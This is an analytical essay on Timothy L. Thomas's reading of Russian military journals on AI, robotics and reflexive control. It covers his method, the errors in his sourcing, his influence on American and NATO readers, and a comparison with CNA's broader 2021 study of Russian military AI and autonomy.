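# Timothy L. Thomas's reading of Russian military writing on AI: its influence and its critics

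## How Thomas worked and what he reported about Russian military AI

Timothy L. Thomas is a retired US Army officer who spent decades reading Russian military publications and explaining them to American readers. He graduated from West Point, became a Soviet specialist, and worked for 27 years at the Foreign Military Studies Office, an Army research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. He then moved to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. He wrote several reports there between 2019 and 2021 that touch on Russian military artificial intelligence (AI).

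Thomas practised open-source analysis, the study of a foreign military from published material such as journals, speeches, laws, news and procurement notices. He clearly favoured the periodicals in which Russian officers and scholars debate war. His reporting on AI drew partly on those periodicals and partly on Russian news, and it fills only a few pages.

### Journals, science and doctrine

Thomas constantly cited two theoretical journals, *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*) and the *Journal of the Academy of Military Science*. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, calls *Military Thought* the flagship journal of the Russian General Staff. Thomas also used *Army Journal* (*Armeyskiy Sbornik*), which has more on tactics and equipment.

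These journals publish what Russians call military science, the officially sponsored study of how wars are changing and how to fight them. It includes debate, forecasts and proposals that the armed forces may never adopt. It differs from military doctrine, which is the state's official view of war and defence.

Thomas (2021), in *Russia's Conduct of War*, describes a 2018 *Army Journal* article in which three authors listed what an assault team for city fighting should contain, including a flamethrower squad and a medical team. They then asked for a change to Article 230 of the ground forces' field manual to match. Their list was a proposal to replace what the manual prescribed, so it does not describe current Russian practice.

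Still, some of the articles Thomas read were attempts to answer questions from the military leadership. Thomas (2020), in *Advanced Weaponry and Russian Military Art of War*, recounts how Valery Gerasimov, the Chief of the General Staff, used a 2013 speech at the Academy of Military Science to ask its members what contemporary war is and what the armed forces must prepare for. Ideas also sometimes enter doctrine, and Fink gives the example of using precision strikes to manage escalation, a concept on which the reserve major general V. M. Burenok had led research.

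### Reading Russian officers in their own terms

Thomas (2019) made the fullest case for the method in *Russian Military Thought*, where he criticised mirror-imaging, the habit of reading one's own concepts into another country's thinking. Western analysts habitually described Russian behaviour as hybrid war, "grey zone" operations between peace and war, or A2AD (anti-access/area denial, the use of long-range weapons to keep an enemy out of a region). Thomas pointed out that Russian officers do not use many of these concepts and may mean something different by the ones they do use. An analyst who starts from a Western label looks for evidence that fits it, never searches for the officers' own terms, and so misses whole lines of work that they discuss openly in print.

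Disorganization, probably his best example, means breaking up an opponent's command, control and information systems so that his forces cannot act together. Thomas considered it a very important new element of Russian military art and thought Western commentators often overlooked it. He had heard Russian scientists apply the idea to information operations at conferences in Moscow in 1995. By 2018 Major General Yuriy Lastochkin, who ran the Defence Ministry's electronic warfare force, was calling the disorganization of enemy command and control the primary goal of electronic warfare. By then the military had also asked each electronic warfare brigade to write a disorganization plan.

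In 2019 a group of authors proposed a way to calculate how much an enemy formation weakens when its control is impaired. A planner first works out the formation's real strength, then reduces that figure according to whether its control is disrupted, upset or completely disabled. A search for "hybrid war" would not find any of this.

Thomas also kept returning to the concept of the initial period of war, the opening phase of a conflict. Russian theorists think this phase may decide the conflict and that a country must prepare for it in peacetime. In *Russia's Conduct of War*, Thomas quotes Putin on the Soviet Union's unreadiness in 1941, and General Makhmut Gareyev, longtime president of the Academy of Military Science, on how the opening phase could predetermine the outcome. S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov, two theorists Thomas cites more than almost anyone, connected the two concepts in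 2012. They wrote that an attacker would use peacetime or a period of threat to disorganize the other side's government and military control systems.

Thomas's method produces findings, but he separates Russian and Western vocabulary a bit too sharply. He quotes a 2015 passage in which Chekinov and Bogdanov describe "new-type" warfare as "a hybrid war". A chapter of *Russian Military Thought* is titled "Connecting GPS Interference with Russia's A2AD Concept", though the same volume lists A2AD among the labels analysts wrongly apply to Russia. Thomas's foreword describes that chapter as being about disorganization, so he may have used the Western term to attract Western readers, but the title still shows how hard it is to stop using such labels, even for someone who warns against them.

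### The working routine

In *Russian Forecasts of Future War*, Thomas (2019) more or less followed his standard procedure. He chose about a dozen articles, interviews and speeches, most of them from 2012 to 2018. Harold Orenstein, a translator in Leavenworth, put several of the important ones into English, and Thomas thanked him in the footnotes each time. Thomas then went through the material author by author, including Naletov on new forms of warfare and Slipchenko on "noncontact" war, and ending with Gerasimov.

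Thomas mostly summarised what Russian military writers said, but his occasional comments were useful. V. A. Kiselev, a professor at a Russian military academy, had sorted modern wars into three kinds and illustrated all of them with American campaigns. Thomas observed that Russia had arguably used all three in Syria. He also liked to count how often a term appeared. Gerasimov said "comprehensive destruction" three times in one 2018 speech, which Thomas found "not reassuring".

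Thomas's last step was to explain what the Russian writing meant for US commanders. *Advanced Weaponry* has a section on the implications for multi-domain operations, the American concept for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together. His advice there and elsewhere tends to be general, such as studying disorganization closely and protecting US systems against it.

He also strayed furthest from his sources at this step. Gareyev had remarked in 2012 that operational maneuver groups, a type of Soviet formation, would "obviously be used in some form or another" in future. In *Russia's Conduct of War*, Thomas expanded this remark into a list of parts for a hypothetical maneuver group in orbit, including lasers, killer satellites and "space junk that comes alive", and wondered whether Russia had already developed one. He labelled this as speculation, but no Russian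 author he cites had proposed it.

### What he reported on robots and AI

AI first comes up, briefly, in January 2019. After summarising a 2017 article on forecasting by V. V. Kruglov and V. I. Yakupov, Thomas noted that "these forecasters" did not mention the changes expected from quantum computing, AI and other discoveries, which might double the difficulty of forecasting. His comment was only about those two writers, but the summaries that follow, which run to 2018, do not mention AI either, though they are full of robots, drones, electronic warfare and weapons based on "new physical principles".

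Two years later he had more. Part Ten of *Russia's Conduct of War* is on robotics, and the core of it is a 2017 article by P. A. Dul'nev in the *Journal of the Academy of Military Science* about storming a town with machines. Dul'nev wanted a family of them:

- heavy platforms with tank-type armour and bulldozer attachments for getting through minefields;
- medium platforms to cover the flanks and hold captured ground;
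- two light types, one of up to 1,000 kilograms for destroying unarmoured equipment and one of up to 300 kilograms for reconnaissance;
- small transport platforms to carry supplies and explosives;
- drones for reconnaissance and for strikes on small targets.

In the attack he imagined, light robots and drones go after mortars and heavy machine guns while longer-range drones keep watch. Heavy robots advance under artillery cover, firing directly at the defenders. Machines open passages through the obstacles. Medium and light robots then protect remote-controlled vehicles that carry explosives to their targets, and sweep the objective afterwards.

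Dul'nev acknowledged that the reconnaissance machines could not yet detect underground lines of communication or map mixed minefields in detail. He also noted that groups of robots struggled to cooperate because each robot had its own control system. He wanted jam-free communication channels and some protection against hostile software.

Little of this is about AI. Dul'nev described a wish list of machines, at least some of them remotely controlled, and the problems he named mostly concerned radio links and compatibility. A reader who counts robots as evidence of military AI would overestimate how much AI Part Ten describes.

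The Syrian material is closer to real use but weaker as evidence. Thomas lists the Uran-9 for reconnaissance, anti-tank work and fire support; the Uran-6 for clearing mines; the Nerekhta; the Soratnik; and the Skarabey, a nearly silent wheeled robot 15 centimetres high for searching tunnels. He takes most of these from a single article in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. An account of a "high-technology" assault by Russian robots and Syrian infantry comes from what he calls a blogosphere report. He does not say how well any of the machines performed.

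In *Russian Lessons Learned in Syria*, Thomas (2020) warned that the only first-hand commentary on the war came from media under Russian and Syrian control. The warning is missing from the robotics pages, where it would have been most useful.

Part Eleven of *Russia's Conduct of War* deals with AI itself. It opens with the national AI strategy that Putin decreed in October 2019 and Russia updated in 2024. The strategy defines AI as a set of technologies that can simulate human cognitive functions, including self-learning, and produce results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. Thomas picks out two fields from the strategy, economics and self-contained robotic and logistic systems.

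Thomas also describes ERA, a military research park that opened in September 2018 at Anapa on the Black Sea. He reports more than 40 laboratories there, 18 of them in one building, and eight fields of work, including robotics, information security and pattern recognition. Six more fields were planned, including AI technologies.

He then turns to officials. Major General O. V. Maslennikov, who headed the Defence Ministry's information systems department, wrote with three co-authors in *Military Thought* in 2019 about moving the armed forces to digital technology. In Thomas's paraphrase, they held that forming and making decisions are "the prerogatives of machines or AI systems". This is the most striking claim in the section, but Thomas gives it only one sentence and does not make clear whether they were describing the present, making a forecast or stating a hope.

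The most specific item is Kashtan ("Chestnut"), a project to build an experimental system for developing and training deep neural networks for a new generation of military systems. Thomas noted drily that the news came out on April Fool's Day, 2020. He did not discuss the budget, but the headline he footnotes gives it as 390 million rubles, or about $5 million at the time. That is enough for a research project but too little to pay for a new generation of military systems.

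Last, he summarises what he calls "an interesting nonmilitary AI article", by Darya Bazarkina and Yevgeny Pashentsev in *Russia in Global Affairs*, about the malicious use of AI in psychological warfare. They discussed deepfakes that set off financial panic or a war, the artificial promotion of content to steer what people think is important, and the hijacking of commercial systems, such as self-driving vehicles used to deliver explosives. They also described "prognostic weapons", which use predictions from big data to influence events such as elections in the user's favour. Thomas thought this had direct implications for the psychological side of Russian information warfare. He may well have been right, but Bazarkina and Pashentsev were describing threats to society, not a Russian military plan.

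### Only one article

In Part Eleven, Thomas states that "only one article in contemporary military journals" had "artificial intelligence" in its title.

The article, published by Ye. O. Bukharov and V. R. Polyakov in *Military Thought* in 2019, was about forecasting rather than weapons. It reviewed the merits and faults of existing prediction methods and proposed artificial neural networks as a better basis for military forecasting. Such networks process data quickly, can build complicated models, and can handle data that was not in their training set. Bukharov and Polyakov were proposing AI as the forecaster's main tool within months of Thomas's remark that Kruglov and Yakupov had left it out.

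The count is wrong, however. Footnote 154 of his own report cites a July 2018 article in *Army Journal* titled "Air Controller with Artificial Intelligence". Fink lists another, a 2018 piece by Burenok and two colleagues on the future of AI in military affairs, in the journal *Vooruzheniye i Ekonomika* ("Armament and Economics"). Thomas did not say what period he meant by "contemporary" or which journals he had checked. He could be right if he meant only the two main theoretical journals over a year or two, but he did not state that limit.

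Counting titles is a crude measure. It misses Maslennikov's article, which discusses AI under the heading of "informatization", and it can include articles about simple automation. Burenok complained in 2021 that Russian writers had a "fashionable tendency" to call simple automated systems AI. He wanted to reserve the word "intellectualization" for machines that learn and can decide under real uncertainty.

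Thomas's count holds up rather well as an impression, though. Fink, who works at CNA, a US federally funded research centre, wrote ten months after him that Russian media coverage of AI weapons was "breathless" while serious analysis remained scarce. The Burenok article she was reviewing had appeared in *Military Thought* in April 2021, three months after Thomas's report, and she expected more to follow. By the end of 2025, there was enough recent Russian writing on AI in war for Puranen and Kukkola (2025) to compare it with Chinese writing in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*. Thomas was reading just before these journals began to publish much more on the subject, so his count is a poor guide to them now.

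The small number of titles about AI also did not mean that Russia was doing little work on it. Four months after Thomas's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the country's civilian and military AI from a wider range of Russian-language sources.

Fink's review also reveals an overlap between two Russian articles. Maslennikov and his co-authors wrote in 2019 that a working quantum computer would break an enemy's codes almost instantly and might help design new weapons, materials and even strategies for waging war. Burenok's 2021 article has nearly the same list in nearly the same order. Thomas had evidently picked up language that was in general use among senior people. But if officers borrow each other's sentences, finding a claim in two journals does not show that two people reached it independently, and studying the writing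 one author at a time can easily make one idea look like a consensus.

### ERA as evidence of commitment

Thomas's conclusion is surprisingly firm given how little he had found. He thinks ERA's list of current and planned research fields indicates a "serious commitment to developing a world-class military" that could compete with any other country's.

A list of fields isn't enough to support that, because it gives no staff numbers, budgets or results. Thomas's description of ERA rests on an unsigned February 2019 news item from an outlet called Abakan AIS, and it covers the ice arena as well as the laboratories. The status of AI at ERA is also unclear. In Part Eleven of his report, Thomas lists AI among six fields still to be added, but in the conclusions he names it among the eight that ERA "has developed". Eurasia Daily Monitor's *‘Special Outsider’* (2019), drawing on a Russian website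 from May 2018, puts AI in the first of ERA's original eight fields, together with information technology and automated control.

Thomas claimed only that Russia was committed to these technologies, not that it had the capability. He ended the section by saying that how and when Russia would use them over the next ten years deserved attention, effectively admitting that he did not know. A new research park with dozens of resident companies and institutes is some evidence that the Defence Ministry was taking technology seriously, but it does not justify the term "world-class".

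### The footnotes

The notes to *Russia's Conduct of War* cite the British author Keir Giles, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Wired* and *The Economist*, although Thomas states in the introduction that he used only Russian sources. The discrepancy is mostly harmless, since the Western sources support side points on hacking, hypersonic missiles and satellites.

In the AI section, Thomas relies heavily on a quotation that he introduces as coming from "another 2019 article". The speaker says that Russia needs cheaper and more effective means to meet its challenges, that it must give AI special attention, and that AI "opens unlimited prospects in perfecting the methods of military confrontation". In the conclusions to Part Eleven, Thomas repeats the thought, credits it to "one Russian theorist", and backs it with Putin's 2017 remark to schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.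 These two statements are the main support for his judgement that AI deserves special attention.

The footnote to the quotation is just "Sukhankin", with no first name, title, publication or page, and the notes contain no fuller reference. The most likely match is Sergey Sukhankin, whom Jamestown's *Strategic Snapshot* lists as the author of a March 2025 analysis of AI in Russian military strategy. Jamestown, a research foundation in Washington, also publishes *Eurasia Daily Monitor*. The quotation is not in that publication's 2019 article on Russian AI and ERA, the obvious place to look, and the original has not been found.

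If the match is right, Sukhankin was probably quoting a Russian speaker, and Thomas took the words from a Western publication without naming that speaker. The "Russian theorist" could then be a senior general or a newspaper columnist, and the quotation's value as evidence depends on which.

Carelessness explains the missing reference better than concealment does. Another note in the report, "Kasakhov and Isaev, pp. 30-35", also lacks a full reference, and a sentence about a 2017 military exercise cites an article from 2009. Thomas was keeping each part to three or four pages, and an author cutting down a longer draft can easily delete a full reference and leave behind the short notes that depend on it. His notes to the journal articles are much better, usually giving author, title, issue and page, so a reader who knows Russian can check what he says about disorganization or Dul'nev's robots.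 But nobody can look up the statement on AI that he relied on most.

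## How his work reached American and NATO readers

Many of Thomas's readers did not read Russian, so they could not have checked even his complete footnotes and relied on him to tell them what Russian officers thought. There is solid evidence of his influence on them in the sponsorship and speaking invitations he received, and strong evidence, on one subject, in citations of his work, but no evidence that it changed any policy.

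### Sponsors and invitations

US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, sponsored several of Thomas's MITRE papers in 2019. They include *Russian Military Thought* and *Electrons, Underwater Cables, Satellites, and Creative Thought* (2019), which is about the Russian military's information environment. The papers share a project number, so they probably came from a single decision to hire him. The command's ECJ39 office sponsored *Russian Military Thought*, and US joint staffs usually give the number J39 to information operations.

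The Army Futures and Concepts Center, which works out how the Army should fight in the future, also sponsored some of his MITRE work. An Army website hosts his study of Chekinov and Bogdanov. All this shows that people in headquarters wanted the material, but not whether they agreed with it or how many of them read it.

His teaching may have mattered as much. A witness biography on Congress's website, *Mr. Timothy L. Thomas*, lists him as an adjunct professor at the Army's Eurasian Institute and an adjunct lecturer at the Air Force Special Operations School. Officers in those classes could have picked up his vocabulary without citing him.

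### What he told Congress

On 15 March 2017, Thomas was one of three witnesses before a House Armed Services subcommittee. He appeared as an expert and did not speak for the Army. The transcript is in the committee's *Crafting an Information Warfare and Counter-Propaganda Strategy for the Emerging Security Environment* (2017).

He told members that Russia divides information war into technical and psychological halves, and that Russian theorists think states now use non-military means four times as often as military ones. He said Russian officers plan by studying trends, making forecasts, setting a strategy, and then developing "forms" and "methods" to carry it out. Forms are organisations, such as the broadcaster RT or new information troops, and methods include hackers, trolls and reflexive control.

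His written testimony included a diagram of what the General Staff calls "new-type warfare". The scenario in the diagram includes disorienting a country's leaders, stirring up its population, launching cyberattacks and covertly deploying special forces.

At a hearing, Representative Trent Franks asked Thomas how to deter Russian hybrid warfare. Thomas replied, "I don't think Russia does hybrid war", and explained the Russian term. Franks asked again in writing after the hearing how to combat "Russian hybrid warfare", and Thomas warned against mirror-imaging.

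His advice on the policy question was muddled. At the hearing he described what American commanders were doing in Europe as a deterrent and said it was "absolutely what is needed". In his written reply he said armoured brigades in Eastern Europe would not deter Putin as long as Putin saw an existential threat to Russia. He recommended confronting Russia at every stage of new-type warfare, preferably while it was still using propaganda and diplomatic pressure, but did not say how.

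### How reflexive control is supposed to work

Thomas's influence is easiest to trace through the concept of reflexive control. In *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004), Thomas defined it as giving an opponent specially prepared information so that he voluntarily makes the decision the sender wants. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematical psychologist, developed the theory in the 1960s.

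An enemy commander bases his decisions on a picture of the situation. Much of it comes from intelligence reports, which he sorts using his own concepts, knowledge and experience. Colonel S. Leonenko called these a "filter". The side attempting reflexive control studies this filter for its weak point, chooses the decision it wants, and sends information that will pass through the filter and make that decision look sensible. It keeps its purpose secret, and the enemy has to reach the decision himself.

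The "reflex" is imitating the enemy's reasoning, and Leonenko counted it in degrees. If side A ignores how side B will behave, A's degree is zero. If A predicts B's behaviour but assumes B isn't doing the same to A, A's degree is one. If B is making that first-degree prediction and A allows for it, A's degree is two, and so on. The side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning.

Major General M. D. Ionov sorted the methods into four groups: applying pressure, giving the enemy false information about the situation, interfering with how he makes decisions, and changing how much time he has to make them. Pressure includes ultimatums, weapons tests, raised alert levels and declarations of war.

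The target can also be a machine. Leonenko argued in 1995 that computers might expose a deception by processing data quickly, but might also be deceived because they lack human intuition.

Russian theorists did not assume any of this would always work. Ionov warned that the enemy might notice and respond in kind. Captain First Rank F. Chausov proposed measuring the risk as the difference between the least a force can achieve, whatever the enemy does, and what the commander expects from his chosen action.

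One example in Thomas's article is from October 1993, when members of the Russian parliament were occupying their building, the White House, in defiance of President Yeltsin. Police let demonstrators overrun one of their communications posts. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation in which two Interior Ministry officers discussed storming the building. One officer kept saying to get "the Chechen", meaning parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov.

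Within minutes Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out on the balcony and told the crowd to seize the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. Thomas concluded that the operation "had indeed worked". According to his footnote, he heard the story from an Interior Ministry lieutenant in Moscow, who might well have known about the broadcast but is a poor source for why Khasbulatov went out on the balcony.

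### Kasapoglu and Kamphuis

In *Russia's Renewed Military Thinking*, a paper for the NATO Defense College in Rome, Kasapoglu (2015) argued that Russia had taken Crimea by combining reflexive control with the Soviet theory of deep operations. To explain reflexive control, he cites Thomas's 2004 article in four consecutive footnotes, then a 1986 American study by Diane Chotikul. His definition includes Thomas's statement that a reflex involves creating "certain model behavioral in the system", quoted with its apparent misprint. He uses many other sources for the rest of the paper, which is largely about airborne and special forces.

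Christian Kamphuis, a major in the Royal Netherlands Army, depended on Thomas much more. In a 2018 article in *Militaire Spectator*, a Dutch military journal, he wrote that the original literature was all in Russian, "a language which the author does not master", so he worked from Dutch and English publications and used Thomas's writings "as a replacement for the original Russian publications". He took his main definition, the filter and two long lists of techniques from Thomas. For Crimea he drew partly on Kasapoglu, who had learned much of the theory from Thomas, so his sources are less independent than they appear in the footnotes.

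Kamphuis also retold the White House story in nearly the same detail. His footnote cites a Radio Free Europe page about the crisis, and he does not mention the lieutenant. Thomas had qualified the story with "reputedly", but Kamphuis dropped the word.

Kamphuis noticed one disagreement among his sources. Keir Giles had written that "reflexive control" was no longer a current phrase in Russian and that "perception management" had partly replaced it. Kamphuis sided with Thomas because the Soviet idea was older than Western thinking on information operations. That doesn't answer Giles, whose claim was about current Russian usage. Thomas (2019), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, gave a better answer by quoting Russian military authors who used the phrase as late as 2017. His examples show that specialists still use it, but not that it is common.

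Others besides Thomas helped bring the theory to the West. Lefebvre himself had moved to the United States in the 1970s, and Clifford Reid explained the theory in English in 1987, a year after Chotikul's study. But Thomas kept following the Russian journals for decades. *Old Tactics, New Tools*, a 2017 paper by Democratic staff of the House Science Committee, uses his definition and calls him "one of the foremost experts" on the subject in the United States.

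These readers adopted his concept more readily than his method. Kasapoglu wrote of hybrid warfare driven by "reflexive control." Kamphuis knew that Russian authors preferred other terms but kept "hybrid warfare" because Western publications used it. Thomas objected to this habit, and *Enemy at the Gates*, published by Marine Corps University, quotes a similar warning from the scholar Dima Adamsky.

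### The risk of one interpreter

When many people rely on one reader of Russian, they also inherit his choices and mistakes. Major General N. I. Turko, an instructor at the General Staff Academy, wrote in 1996 about the danger to Russia of reflexive control "by the opposing side". Thomas summarised this as a judgement that reflexive control matters more than traditional firepower in achieving military objectives. Kamphuis, citing a different author, presented a similar claim as the view of Russia as a whole, and a photo caption in his article credits it to Gerasimov.

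Colonel S. A. Komov's list of techniques, which includes distraction, overload and pacification, changed in a similar way. Komov called them "intellectual" methods of information warfare. Thomas judged, plausibly, that Komov had renamed reflexive control (RC). Kamphuis's article calls the techniques the "basic elements of RC", and a Dutch reader would not know that the label was an American's interpretation.

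Thomas's 2019 update contains a plainer error. He describes V. L. Makhnin as writing "about the conflict in Ukraine" in the first issue of *Military Thought* for 2013. Russia did not seize Crimea until 2014, so Makhnin cannot have been discussing that war. Makhnin had described in general terms how one side can break an opponent's will by moving from cooperation to conflict, and Thomas applied the idea to Ukraine. Thomas also cites Makhnin's article in a footnote to a sentence about separatist territory. A reader who doesn't know Russian could easily conclude that a Russian theorist had described the Ukraine campaign as reflexive control, which would be important evidence if true.

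Thomas also stretched the concept of reflexive control. A 2011 Defence Ministry document defined information war as including "forcing a State to make decisions" in its opponents' interests, and he said this was no different from reflexive control. But under his own 2004 definition, the victim must choose voluntarily. Some Russian authors also write of "forcing" the enemy, so the confusion is partly theirs, but the ministry passage he quotes does not use the term "reflexive control".

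None of this suggests bad faith. The practical remedy is for more people to translate and check each other's work, as some already do. For instance, the Irregular Warfare Center's *Russian Information Warfare Strategy* uses a newly translated Russian article to examine misconceptions in the West.

### Easy to see, hard to prove

Critics can fairly object that reflexive control is easy to see everywhere but very hard to prove in a particular case, because an analyst would have to show that Russia chose in advance the decision it wanted its target to make, sent information to bring that decision about, and succeeded because of that information.

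Kasapoglu's account of Crimea falls short of this. He points to the snap exercises that Russia held from 26 February 2014, which Russian sources said involved some 150,000 troops and 880 tanks. The exercises deterred Kyiv and drew its attention away from Crimea. But a government facing such a force has reason to be cautious, whether or not anyone has studied its filter. Ionov's list includes demonstrations of force, so the exercises can be called reflexive control, but the term adds nothing to "deterrence" here.

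Kamphuis's example of NATO troops in the Baltic states has the same difficulty. Some contingents restricted their soldiers' movements to avoid incidents that Russian media could exploit. He suggested that Russia might have wanted the soldiers cut off from local people all along. Yet Russian media would also have benefited if the soldiers had gone out and got drunk. He admitted that readers might become paranoid and advised them to keep asking who benefits. That is a poor test, since Russia can benefit from many Western decisions it did nothing to cause.

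The House Science Committee Democrats went further and said Russia had tried to use reflexive control on American voters in 2016. They cited Russian texts from 2001 and 2004 about information weapons, one of which discussed influencing presidential elections. Russia did interfere in the election, but the interference's resemblance to those texts doesn't show that Russian operatives were applying Lefebvre's theory.

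Russians make the same kind of claim about Americans. Thomas reported that some regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, as a classic case of reflexive control that tricked Moscow into ruinous spending. Some also wondered whether the idea of information warfare was another American trick.

The best reply comes from Thomas's 2019 update, where he wrote that Russia does not use reflexive control "constantly everywhere" but that analysts should always consider the possibility. Russian officers do work on reflexive control. In 2015 V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin proposed a dedicated force to study opponents and recommend ways of controlling them. A commander who receives suspiciously convenient intelligence loses little by asking whether someone wanted him to have it, and he can take precautions without proof.

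This is good advice for a commander, but it doesn't help a historian decide whether reflexive control explains what happened in Crimea. It can also encourage Western analysts to see the West as the target of every Russian plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argues that the Kremlin's information war is mainly meant to protect the regime at home, and warns against assuming that the West is its main target.

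### Policy, and AI

No available document credits Thomas's work with a policy decision. Before he testified, Congress had expanded the State Department's Global Engagement Center to counter propaganda by foreign states, so his testimony cannot have caused that change. *Old Tactics, New Tools* was a report by minority staff, who could recommend action but not order it.

Kamphuis's article grew out of a bulletin on the Russian motor rifle brigade he had written for the commander of the Dutch army's Land Training Center. He recommended that the Dutch armed forces look into using reflexive control themselves, but there is no sign that they did.

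Thomas may have had an effect despite the lack of a paper trail, since European Command does not publish most of its planning and ideas often spread without credit. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, now describes the Kremlin's main effort as shaping its opponents' decisions. That is close to what Thomas had been telling Americans for years, but the idea could also have come from Lefebvre, Chotikul or the Russian journals.

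His influence on Western views of Russian AI is much harder to find. Kasapoglu, the House staff and Kamphuis drew on his work on information war, and all wrote before his main pages on AI appeared in January 2021. Readers interested in AI soon had fuller studies by Fink and by Edmonds and colleagues.

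## How Bendett, CNA and later researchers study Russian military AI

Edmonds, Bendett, Fink and their colleagues at CNA read the military journals too, but alongside laws, budgets, official speeches, company brochures and newspapers. Since 2022, analysts have also been able to examine weapons captured in Ukraine. An article in *Military Thought* can show what an officer wants, but not whether the ministry paid for it or a factory built it.

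Samuel Bendett has studied Russian military AI for years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington lists him in its profile, *Samuel Bendett*, as an adviser in CNA's Russia Studies Program who researches Russian drones, robots and AI. He is also an honorary "mad scientist" in the US Army's Mad Scientist programme.

### CNA's 2021 report

Bendett co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* with Jeffrey Edmonds, Anya Fink, Mary Chesnut, Dmitry Gorenburg, Michael Kofman, Kasey Stricklin and Julian Waller. They spent a year on the nearly 250-page report for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office then responsible for getting AI into military use.

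The project started as a newsletter on recent Russian AI news. Some issues had "spotlights" on a military project or an organisation. The team used the issues to work out how ministries, companies and institutes were connected and what to research further. The twenty-second issue, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021), is dated 12 March. The twenty-third, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), is dated 8 October, so the "biweekly" series stopped for almost seven months around the time the main report came out.

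Edmonds and colleagues collected legal documents, official statements, product information, military journals and conference proceedings, all in Russian. The chapter on government used mostly official documents, while the military chapter relied more on Russian news reports. They warned that many of the people who speak and write about AI in these sources do not necessarily understand it. To compensate, they consulted CNA's specialists in AI and autonomy, but did not attempt a technical review.

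The weak point of CNA's military chapter is its reliance on news reports. The chapter describes a 2019 naval drill in the Caspian with "AI elements", an air defence exercise in Crimea, a radar base that used AI to match weapons to targets, and a Pantsir air defence system that ranks threats by itself. The footnotes for all four lead to one newspaper, *Izvestia*. Thomas had the same problem when he took most of his examples of robots in Syria from a single article in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. CNA hedges more than he did, with phrases like "purported" and "according to the press reports".

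### What CNA found

The Russian military wanted AI mainly to handle information so that commanders could decide faster, and to give machines more autonomy. Edmonds and colleagues trace the first aim to old weaknesses. The Soviet army had plenty of firepower but struggled to see the battlefield, and Russian reconnaissance performed badly in the 2008 war with Georgia.

Much of the effort went into automated control systems, which collect data from different units and pass it to commanders. In the June 2019 exercise in Crimea, one such system connected S-400 and Pantsir air defences with aircraft and the Black Sea forces against a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles. People still operated the system, but the Defence Ministry hoped that AI would later find targets and distribute missile strikes on its own.

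Russia's top military command centre, the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, reportedly uses AI to collect and organise information. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said in 2019 that Russia had a system for predicting wars. It would store details of past conflicts, such as how many ships and aircraft the attackers had gathered before bombing Yugoslavia, and sound an "alarm clock" when it detected a similar build-up elsewhere. CNA compared this with an American research project on recognising complex events and noted that earlier systems had either failed to match such patterns to real events or needed too much manual training. It found little information on how Shoigu's system coded past wars or learned from mistakes.

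CNA's researchers were also careful in describing Russia's nuclear weapons. Putin had announced several new ones in 2018, and CNA's table of them lists guidance as the AI or autonomy feature for all five. For Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, CNA pointed out that planning a route across an ocean is fairly simple compared with what other robots were already doing. Thomas doesn't make this kind of check in his pages on robots.

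In April 2021, Russia was reported to be setting up its first unit armed with ground robots, an experimental one meant to show how the army might use them. The researchers also found that the Russian military had no clear set of official definitions for autonomy. Its encyclopedia defines a robotic system as one that can act both autonomously and with an operator in the loop, so a reader can't tell from the word "robot" in a Russian source how much the machine does on its own.

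Russia's wider AI industry was weak. It depended on state companies and federal money, and it was short of experts, many of whom had left for better-paid jobs abroad. Chatham House (2021) counted research papers and found that between 2010 and 2018, American researchers published 58 times as many on machine learning as Russians did, and 42 times as many on computer vision. Such counts reflect a country's research base reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to what its army can field, since an army can buy chips and copy software developed elsewhere.

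### Who makes the decision?

The two methods differ most visibly on whether Russian officers want machines to make decisions in war. Thomas's paraphrase of Maslennikov's 2019 article describes decisions as "the prerogatives of machines or AI systems". Anyone who read only that paraphrase would think the Defence Ministry planned to hand command to computers.

Edmonds and colleagues found that the prevalent view was that an operator has to stay in the decision cycle, for both military and ethical reasons. But they also found officers who thought full autonomy was inevitable, partly because those officers believed the United States and China were moving toward it.

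| Who | When | View |
|---|---|---|
| Burenok and two colleagues | 2018 | Worried about AI that sets its own goals and removes the operator |
| Yuri Borisov, then deputy defence minister | 2018 | People make these technologies, which will not work without people |
| Vitaly Davydov, deputy head of Russia's defence research agency | 2020 | Robots will gradually replace soldiers, but a person will set the task and keep control |
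| Putin | 2020 | AI systems should be "faithful assistants" under human control |
| Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy | 2021 | Greater autonomy is inevitable, and people will move from controlling robots to setting them tasks |
| Colonel D. V. Galkin and two colleagues | 2021 | Machines might fully replace people at the tactical level, but people should make the final decision on nuclear weapons |

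CNA rightly concluded that Russian military thinking did not make clear where human control would end, though the Russian views fit together better than CNA suggested. Galkin's answer depended on the level of command, while Davydov and Zarudnitsky both described a person choosing the task and a robot working out how to do it. Neither man addressed the harder question of whether a person would approve each target.

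The sentence Thomas reported may also claim less than it appears to. In 2020, Maslennikov and his co-authors published another article in *Military Thought*, on "intellectualization", the Russian term for building machine learning and other AI into weapons and command systems. CNA, apparently drawing on that article, defines the term as the widespread introduction of AI that can perform creative functions "traditionally considered the prerogative of a person". That wording just defines AI as machines that do what only people used to do. If the 2019 article had a similar line, Thomas turned a definition into a claim about who should command when he paraphrased it.

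The 2020 article supports this reading because it describes AI as adding to an officer's professional experience, with predictive power that people lack. Only the Russian text of the 2019 article can show whether this reading is correct. Until someone checks it, Thomas's sentence is weak evidence that anyone in the Defence Ministry wanted machines in charge.

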